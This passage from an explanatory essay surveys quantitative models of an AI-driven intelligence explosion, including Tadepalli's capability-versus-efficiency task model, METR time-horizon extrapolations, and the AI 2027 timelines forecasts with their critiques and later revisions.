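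L = 1 + 5 · f · L + 1 · f · L, and therefore L = 1 / (1 − 6f)

With f at 13%, L is about 4.5, so 1% more chips eventually leads to 4.5% more AI labour. Output rises through capital, which gets a weight of one-third, through AI labour in production, with a weight of ⅔ · f, and through research on everything else, which has a return of about 0.3. The total is

⅓ + ⅔ · f · L + 0.3 · f · L

Growth becomes explosive when this exceeds 1, because each 1% increase in chips then yields enough output to pay for a further increase of more than 1%. That happens when f is a little over 13%. The close match with the published threshold is partly luck, since the inputs are rounded and the real model has more detail. The result depends heavily on the return to chip research. If that return were 1 instead of 5, f would have to be about 29%. The economists likewise find that automating a task in chip research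 contributes several times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

Even below the threshold, automation has a large effect. In their model, automating 8% is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Just above the threshold, however, the explosion can take many decades, as it can when r is only slightly above 1. In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

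These results assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that the tasks only people can do never hold back total output. Davidson and colleagues consider this unrealistic and believe such bottlenecks are important. They argue that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because the remaining bottlenecks then keep shrinking. In a more realistic economy, the speed of automation matters as well as its extent, so we should not necessarily expect an explosion at 13% automation.

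There is also little evidence so far that AI has affected the whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If they are right, the loops that run through the whole economy will contribute little in that time, although an individual AI company's revenue could still grow quickly.

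### The data that laboratories could publish

Much of what the model needs is probably already in the laboratories' accounts. Cunningham and colleagues consider three gaps the most serious: how fast efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and inference, and how much AI contributes to their discoveries. Their full list includes the following requests:

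| What researchers want to estimate | Data they would like to have |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Training compute of models released since 2024, and efficiency gains measured at several scales |
| Growth of research effort | Numbers of researchers and engineers by seniority; spending on experiments and on inference for research, by area and over time; total research spending with an index of input prices |
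| How well labour can replace chips | Results from teams given random amounts of labour and computing power |
| How much better AI adds to research | Randomised trials of more capable models; agents' results on real training problems; interviews with staff about where AI falls short |
| The role of data and post-training | Spending on data, and computing power used for post-training |
| The strength of the economic loops | Revenue over time, and how the cost of raising money changes as models improve |

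Some of these would be cheap. For example, the trial of labour and chips could use AI agents instead of people. A laboratory could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If they expected little from doubling either alone but a lot from doubling both, chips would probably limit an explosion. The answers would only be opinions, but there is very little other evidence.

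A randomised trial of more capable models would be the most direct way to measure u. With a gap of one ECI point, a difference of 9% or 15% in research output could easily be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between teams. With models five points apart, an effect at the 15% threshold would make the teams with the better model about 2.2 times as productive, compared with 1.5 times for an effect of 9% a point. The trial would have to measure finished research improvements, since writing much more code might do little to speed up discovery.

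## What AI can do and how cheaply it does it

Jones's equation adds all research effort into a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than he does. It also implies that a company could make up for anything its AI can't do by running more copies.

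Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, instead divides research into tasks that can't easily substitute for one another. AI progress raises both capability, by which he means the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work that each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to grow fast enough. On his estimates, capability probably grows fast enough, but efficiency is too close to the threshold to tell.

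The apple-picking model also limits what extra copies of an agent can achieve, but it assumes AI labour is plentiful. In Tadepalli's model, the company runs its AI researchers on a fixed number of chips, so AI labour grows only if efficiency improves.

### Research as a set of tasks

Let L be the labour of the human researchers, X the labour that AI supplies (in the same units) and α the share of tasks that AI can do. If the company divides its people and chips among the tasks as well as possible, its research output is

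R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli assumes it is below 1, so neglected tasks hold back the rest. The formula applies until AI has so many tasks to cover that people could usefully help with some of them. From then on, R is L + X.

With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the formula gives the following research output, where 1 is what the people would produce without AI:

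| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |

If AI can do only 20% of the tasks, more AI labour adds almost nothing to output, because people still have to do the other 80%. But if AI supplies only ten times as much labour as people do, even an AI that could do every task wouldn't raise output above 11, the total supply of labour (1 from people and 10 from AI). Output becomes very large only if capability and efficiency both increase.

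### Why both have to grow

Tadepalli links capability and efficiency to A, the level of technology in Jones's equation. When A rises by 1%, each chip yields η per cent more AI labour, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. With a fixed number of people and chips, progress keeps accelerating if

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

As before, λ describes duplicated work and β describes rising difficulty. If η is 1, the condition on efficiency is λ > β, the same as for AI that does all the research.

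If efficiency grows fast enough but capability doesn't, AI gets through its own tasks faster and faster, and the company has to wait for people to do theirs. Research output can't exceed L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), which gives the "unlimited" column in the table. Halving the share of human tasks raises this ceiling almost sixfold with σ at 0.61, but only doubles it with σ at 0. If the human share shrinks too slowly, the ceiling doesn't rise enough to offset the growing difficulty, and progress slows.

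If capability grows fast enough but efficiency doesn't, AI can soon do nearly every task, but the same chips have to be spread across all of them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Without enough efficiency gains, even a versatile AI workforce can't keep up as research gets harder.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two models of the wider economy. In one, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, tasks that resist automation slow growth. In the other, by Davidson and colleagues, growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's condition on μ defines how fast that is for AI research.

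Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives an efficiency return, λη/β, and a capability return, λμ/((1 − σ)β). Both must exceed 1 for the conditions to hold. In the long run, the smaller return determines how strongly progress accelerates or slows.

Progress can still speed up for a while if one return is too low. In an invented example, AI can already do half of the tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as people do. With a capability return of 3.45 and an efficiency return of only 0.8, progress accelerates until AI can do almost 90% of the tasks, then slows. At the peak, research output has risen about fivefold, but the growth rate of A is less than 80% higher than at the start because further improvements have become harder to find.

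In this model, humans always keep some tasks, although their share can become tiny. The model therefore doesn't describe a company that has already replaced all its researchers, which is where Eth and Davidson begin. But it uses the speed of automation, which researchers can try to measure today.

### From time horizons to a share of the work

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Researchers at Anthropic sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of work and rated how far AI had automated each, but they published only totals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges governments to obtain better information on automation inside AI companies.

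Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He ranks tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The share of tasks AI can do then depends on how much of people's working time goes into tasks of each length. For long tasks, he assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working time spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). If h is the horizon, the share of work that only people can do is therefore

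1 − α = constant · h^(−k)

Tadepalli estimates k from 96 METR tasks with measured human completion times. He gets 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the working time in this sample. Tasks longer than eight hours make up 37%, while the fitted curve implies 30%.

The human share shrinks at k times the growth rate of the horizon. Some of the horizon's past growth came from larger training runs, which a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't repeat, so Tadepalli counts only the 46% of past growth that he attributes to better software.

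### Both conditions hold in about half of the simulations

As continuous rates, Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and the growth of research effort at 0.86. The 0.86 is based on staff numbers at leading laboratories, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency return is therefore

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, he uses a horizon that doubles every 131 days, which is a growth rate of 1.93 a year. The return is

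(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. The 0.39 is 1 − σ. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, so Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy. Even with σ at 0, the capability return would be about 1.3.

He then drew 200,000 random sets of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published estimates:

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
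|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Only capability grows fast enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the other 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and the data are too poor to support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower return in 80% of the draws.

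The median capability return is well below the central estimate because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up. Almost three-quarters of the values drawn for each are lower than Tadepalli's central value.

To find out which inputs matter most, he calculated how much the variation in the outcome (explosion or no explosion) would shrink, on average, if researchers knew one input exactly. Knowing efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variation, knowing the growth of research effort would remove 11%, and knowing any one of the other four inputs would remove at most 2%. Of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth, 85% produce an explosion, compared with none of the fifth with the slowest. These figures cover only uncertainty about the inputs, not about whether the model is right.

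### How fast is AI getting cheaper to run?

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to inference, because inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. Tadepalli divides the rest equally among pre-training (0.99 a year), computer vision (0.92) and pre-training improvements that work equally well at any scale (0.09).

The 0.09 comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the two improvements that need large training runs are excluded, the gain implied by its results is only about 2.6-fold in 11 years. Values this low may be realistic for a company with a fixed stock of chips, but they almost never occur in Tadepalli's simulation, because he averages the four estimates before adding uncertainty around the average.

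The inference estimate, 1.17 a year or 3.2-fold, is from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). They tracked the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, between April 2024 and November 2025. To avoid mistaking lower profit margins for technical progress, they looked at open-weight models, which face stiff price competition because anyone can run them. They also divided out falling hardware costs.

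The estimate uses 35 prices and has a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. It includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With all 72 prices for open-weight models, the annual gain becomes 0.85-fold, meaning costs rose slightly, although the interval again includes some improvement. The restriction makes sense because a company would presumably run the models that offer the best value, but it also removes many of the models that brought no progress.

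The rate also varies greatly with the level of performance. Before any adjustment for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The cost of running the record-holding model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This rising cost is a problem for Tadepalli's model, in which a chip is as productive on newly automated tasks as on old ones. If the hardest tasks that AI can do take far more computing, average efficiency will grow more slowly than efficiency on a fixed task.

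Newer price data give less support for an explosion. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) combined list prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. For a given level of capability, the price per token (the unit of text that models process) fell at a rate of 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40% a year, between January 2025 and July 2026. It didn't fall from January to July 2026. The data also don't establish that the price of a completed task fell. But list prices can differ from costs, and Zhu's index covers the whole market rather than the cheapest model at each level. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data can't be used to test it.

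Other summaries of algorithmic progress, mostly in training, disagree just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives threefold to 60-fold. Dividing by the same growth in research effort, 0.86, produces very different efficiency returns:

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Yearly gain | Efficiency return |
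|---|---|---|
| Pre-training improvements that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Price per token, from Zhu | 1.7-fold | 0.6 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2-fold | 0.8 |
| Tadepalli's average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Inference on open-weight models, from Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6-fold | 2.1 |
| *The Closing Window*, high end | 60-fold | 4.8 |

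Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress should focus on efficiency. At his central estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would rule out an explosion. But if efficiency grew sixfold a year, the return would have to fall by more than half, so the advice is hard to apply without better measurements.

A company might also be able to ease this bottleneck itself. In Tadepalli's model, capability and efficiency both follow from A, so the company can't move researchers to whichever is holding it back. It could if inference had its own feedback loop, like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe. Developers can also reduce running costs by training a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can make inference about ten times cheaper.

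### Some short tasks are hard

Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. An experienced researcher may take an hour to decide which of several projects is worth pursuing, and AI might still do this badly long after it can complete routine programming jobs that take a person a week. METR's tasks require little of this kind of judgement. They have a clear scope and automatic scoring. On METR's 16-point scale for messiness, they average 3.2 and none scores above 8.

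In Tadepalli's model, a small group of tasks that AI never learned would prevent an explosion. If these tasks made up 10% of research, output could never exceed 367 times the human level with σ at 0.61, or ten times with σ at 0. The company could still make very rapid progress before reaching the higher limit.

The model also assumes that AI can do a task either completely or not at all. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that partial automation, in which AI does the part of a task it can do cheaply and people do the rest, is often the most common outcome, and that the step from partial to full automation is "disproportionately expensive" for most tasks. The assumption could make Tadepalli's estimate of capability growth too high if people still have to check AI's work on tasks well within its horizon. It could also make the estimate too low, because AI can help with parts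 of projects far too long for it to complete alone.

Tadepalli's model still lets quantity replace quality within a single task. It treats an AI that does a task superbly as equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower cost, so his objection about Radford and the students applies here too. He acknowledges this but finds the assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research.

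### A curve based on 15 tasks

The estimate of k uses only the 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including shorter tasks lowers k sharply, whereas k would stay about the same if the Pareto distribution also held for those tasks. The last two columns are calculated with Tadepalli's formulas, using his central values for the other inputs.

| Tasks included | Number of tasks | k | Remaining human work automated per doubling of the horizon | Capability return |
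|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% | 3.45 |
| Over 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% | 1.9 |
| Over 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% | 1.4 |

Tadepalli has a good reason to use the longest tasks, since future systems will have longer horizons. But the longest task in the sample took people 18.5 hours, so the sample is weak evidence about projects that take weeks or months. METR also chose the mix of tasks, and AI researchers may divide their time quite differently.

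Two other sources give values of k as high or higher. The value is 1.34 for tasks from 44 occupations and 1.87 for the work of experienced open-source developers. However, METR asked the developers for tasks of two hours or less, which would make long tasks seem rarer than they are.

The capability condition holds with any of these values. With the other inputs at their central values, it would fail only if k were below about 0.38, meaning that a doubling of the horizon would automate less than 23% of the remaining human work. That is possible if much of AI research consists of very long projects, but none of the three datasets can show whether it does.

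### The computing power left out of the model

Software's 46% share of horizon growth is also uncertain. Tadepalli calculates it from the 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute and Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, which is 1.27 a year with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 3.61. Other data give shares of 40% and 52%. The capability condition would fail only if the share were below about 13%, again with the other inputs at their central values.

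This calculation attributes all of the growth to software and training compute, but newer models also use more compute when they answer. Gundlach and colleagues find that progress on GPQA Diamond is only about half as fast when the cost of running the models is held constant, though the difference is much smaller for mathematics and software engineering. Even if half of the software gains in time horizons depended on this extra compute, the capability return would still be about 1.7.

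Computing power for experiments could change the result much more. Tadepalli leaves it out, along with any limit from training compute, and describes his model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute to an explosion. Including it in research effort raises the growth rate of that effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, which lowers the efficiency return to 0.8 and the capability return to about 2.6.

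Holding experiments fixed also raises the threshold for an explosion. Suppose experiments contribute two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third, roughly Ho and Whitfill's weights for OpenAI, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Both returns would then have to exceed 3. Neither does, so there would be no explosion unless better algorithms also made experiments cheaper.

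## Forecasts from shrinking doubling times

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how much of AI research AI can already do. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used it to estimate when AI would take over the programming. They published the model alongside AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027, to show why they found 2027 plausible. The model assumes that each doubling of the horizon may take less time than the last, and this assumption can move the forecast by years.

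### Ten times the first doubling

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company could also run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. To estimate the date, they took the current time horizon, guessed what horizon such a system would need, and worked out how long the doublings in between would take.

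If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the total for infinitely many doublings is

T · (1 + d + d² + ...) = T / (1 − d)

If d is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes ten times as long as the first. A follows this pattern when dA/dt is proportional to A^p, with a growth exponent p of about 1.15.

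Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for the most recent part of that period. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9), the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is December 2028 counting from March 2025. Lifland gave this case a probability of 45%, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Both gave most of the remaining probability to a constant doubling time, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% longer than the last.

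They disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work. Lifland thought it would need a horizon of about six months on real projects, and that an AI would have to reach ten years on METR's tidier tasks before it could achieve that. The table shows how many months it takes to get from a 15-minute horizon to each threshold, and includes 10,000 years for comparison.

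| Horizon needed | Doublings | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 71 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 168 | 73 | 37 |
| 10,000 years | 26 | 504 | 118 | 42 |
| Infinite | | Never | Never | 45 |

With a constant doubling time, Lifland's threshold takes more than two years longer to reach than Jurkovic's. If doubling times shrink, the gap is only eight months, and a threshold of 10,000 years comes five months after Lifland's.

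### From a curve to a date

These figures don't include AI's help with AI research. The 10% rule is a claim about tasks, that going from one month to two is easier than going from one hour to two. Lifland and Jurkovic added AI's help separately, so progress accelerates in their model even when the doublings don't get easier. In Lifland's median case, AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. They also added about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release.

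Without the feedback, Lifland's median inputs and the 10% rule give a date of about mid-2028 for a superhuman coder, compared with January 2027 when the feedback is included. When he let all the inputs vary, the median date was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

A second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. It then adds time for the differences between those problems and a real job, such as enormous codebases and the lack of automatic scoring. For the lack of scoring, Jurkovic added three months, Lifland six, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch 18. The resulting medians were 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. After the forecasters allowed for factors outside the models, their overall medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033.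 The scenario's date was therefore earlier than all three overall medians, although it was among the most likely single years in the models.

### Does the starting point matter?

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the starting horizon doesn't appear in T / (1 − d). If AI started from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need almost 36 extra doublings. With the same T and d, these would delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months.

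In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, replies that T shouldn't stay the same. The group thinks the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. If we run the 10% rule backwards from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the next doubling would take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after 163 years.

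The reply deals with the nanosecond example, but the date still depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. The next table gives the months until the horizon becomes infinite, again assuming no feedback from AI.

| First doubling | d = 0.85 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.92 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 23 | 35 | 44 | 70 |
| 4.5 months | 30 | 45 | 56 | 90 |
| 7 months | 47 | 70 | 88 | 140 |

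The available data can't narrow this down much. titotal showed that several quite different curves fit the past horizons and then diverge, and the group agreed.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, and it did so poorly. The main cause was a bug in how the code increased AI's contribution over time. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing this moved the median date back by about nine months. After the fix, the curve with shrinking doublings matched the past much better, though the group admits that this was luck, since they hadn't tested it before publication.

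A larger correction came from another critic, Peter Johnson. The original model implied that if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress would stay twice as fast forever. In Jones's equation, this means setting the difficulty parameter, β, to zero. Allowing for diminishing returns added 13 months to the median in May 2025. Together, all the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

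titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theoretical or empirical support. The authors replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who is deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about the next decade, and a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. This is a reasonable defence of building such models, but it doesn't make their median dates reliable. Corrections to the code and the equations moved this one by more than two years without any new evidence about AI.

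### Why doublings might get easier

The authors now think they should have given shrinking doubling times more than a 45% chance. Their first argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures tasks by how long people take. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon can't keep growing by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, because it would never become infinite. But this only shows that growth must speed up eventually, and the trend could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon became infinite. The authors also allow that even a superintelligent system's success rate might fall below 80% on extremely long tasks.

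The second argument is that doublings at different task lengths require different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly require better planning and noticing mistakes, which help with every long task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI has already reached this stage on software tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent that can keep finding and fixing its own errors can keep working for as long as the task requires. This may not be true of work that is hard to check, where the same agents often fail to notice their mistakes.

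Lifland tried to estimate d by asking himself how hard different doublings would be, before looking at what his answers implied. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7, so the 10% rule may be too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones. He kept the rule because it is simple, but changed the median d to 0.92. He calls this weak evidence, though there is little other evidence available.

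The faster doublings since 2024 don't settle whether doublings get easier either. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, notes that progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including some where he wouldn't expect doublings to get easier. He thinks a more likely cause is that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. They can't keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected the trend to slow down again.

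### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both earlier methods. It makes the horizon depend on effective compute, which grows as the company gets more chips and better software, rather than extending the horizon directly over time. The forecast horizon therefore grows more slowly if investment or hiring slows, and faster if AI helps with the research.

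The model has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. This stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs people for its software research. The third is the possible intelligence explosion.

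The distinction between coding and taste matters when chips are scarce, because faster coding soon produces more experiments than the company can run, while better taste increases what the company learns from each one. The authors therefore expect improvements in taste to drive most of any explosion, and further improvements in coding to matter less and less.

Forethought expresses all software progress as an equivalent number of extra AI researchers and asks whether r is above 1. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit. Its model combines three estimates: how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. These determine whether better taste alone would make AI's contribution to research double faster and faster.

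In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they shrink at least as quickly as in the group's earlier model of this stage, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The group had estimated r for that model crudely, from a single guess about how long human researchers would need for one step. The new median is closer to an r below 1, but progress can still be very fast because the company keeps buying chips. Lifland's version gives a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year.

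With median inputs, the new model forecasts the superhuman coder in December 2031, nearly five years later than the old model's forecast of January 2027. About two of those years come from a smaller contribution by AI before the milestone. Three other changes add about a year each: updated estimates for the time horizon, slower growth in chips and staff, and counting computing power as an input to research.

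The shape of the curve still matters a great deal. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing shrinking doubling times with a constant one delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the constant doubling time is four months, as it seems to have been recently, the date is 2030. The choice of which part of the record to extrapolate can therefore matter almost as much as the choice between constant and shrinking doubling times.

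### Three routes to the automated coder

The forecasts moved earlier again in the spring of 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They now define the milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

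*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) changed the medians only slightly, but it added the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up that company's programmers) as alternatives to the time horizon. Its authors had grown dissatisfied with the time horizon because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

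The authors prefer uplift and assume that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the added part doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The added part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows of the table change one of his estimates at a time.

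| Uplift now | Doubling time of the added part | Uplift needed | Months | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

An uplift of 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, which comes from a METR study. The uplift of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and the full model implies 32. The dates range over only two and a half years, so this method is less sensitive than one that depends on whether the horizon becomes infinite.

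The doubling time is the weakest of the three inputs. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The paper lengthens this to three and a half months because the model in the later survey was unusually good for its date. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the growth may come from comparing different groups and different averages. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is based partly on the opinions of other researchers, who think uplift is growing more slowly than the surveys suggest.

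The revenue forecast extends a relationship with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. It then relies on a guess about how much such a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

All three methods gave similar dates. This is fairly weak evidence for those dates, though Kokotajlo takes it as a reason for somewhat more confidence. Each method only estimates how much effective compute the automated coder needs, and the same model then converts each estimate into a date, so an error in its assumptions about chips or software would affect all three. The same few people also chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results as they chose, but they acknowledge that they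 may have steered towards their existing views, and Lifland had already seen what a simpler version of the uplift method predicted.

The August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by, for example, a government. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this. The group's supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the group hadn't thought much about it, and some members explicitly assumed there would be none. The change in medians since 2025 therefore isn't a reliable measure of how beliefs about the technology changed. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

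The August version also simulates the training of each new model, which makes the fastest explosions less likely. Earlier versions left out this delay, which Ord criticises other models for omitting. Halstead suspects that the August version still leaves out other unavoidable delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum of six months for the step from the automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts.

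### How fast is reality compared with AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project has compared the many specific predictions in its AI 2027 scenario with what happened. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August 2026, the project estimated the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

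The increase from 65% doesn't show that progress is catching up with the scenario, because the authors changed the test. They dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, and began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, so progress on uplift looks especially slow partly because AI 2027 started from too high a figure.

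A pace score can show that a scenario is badly wrong about the near future. If benchmark scores or revenue had stalled in 2025, no reasonable way of combining the measures would have given 65%. But the scenario's later dates depend on whether doubling times are shrinking, and a single score provides very little evidence about that.

Suppose a scenario follows the 10% rule, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. If actual doublings shrink in the same way but the first takes six months, progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace at every date, and the horizon becomes infinite after five years. If every doubling instead takes 5.4 months, the horizon never becomes infinite, but progress has also run at 75% of the scenario's pace after 16 months, roughly the time between the scenario's publication and the August grading. After three years, the figure is still 75% in the first case but has fallen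 to 63% in the second.

A series of scores on the same measures would therefore be more informative than any single score. Converting a score of 75% into a date in mid-2027 assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold in the same way, only more slowly, including the acceleration that the score was too early to test.

Some predictions can't be measured on a scale of pace. The authors were pleased with their description of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation". They had predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects in mid-2026, but they saw no sign that it had.

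### Projects that take months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) extends the trend in METR's time horizon, which by the paper's estimate has doubled about every three months since 2024, without assuming that the doubling time will shrink. If the trend continued, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a human expert several months by mid-2028, which is as long as many AI research projects take.

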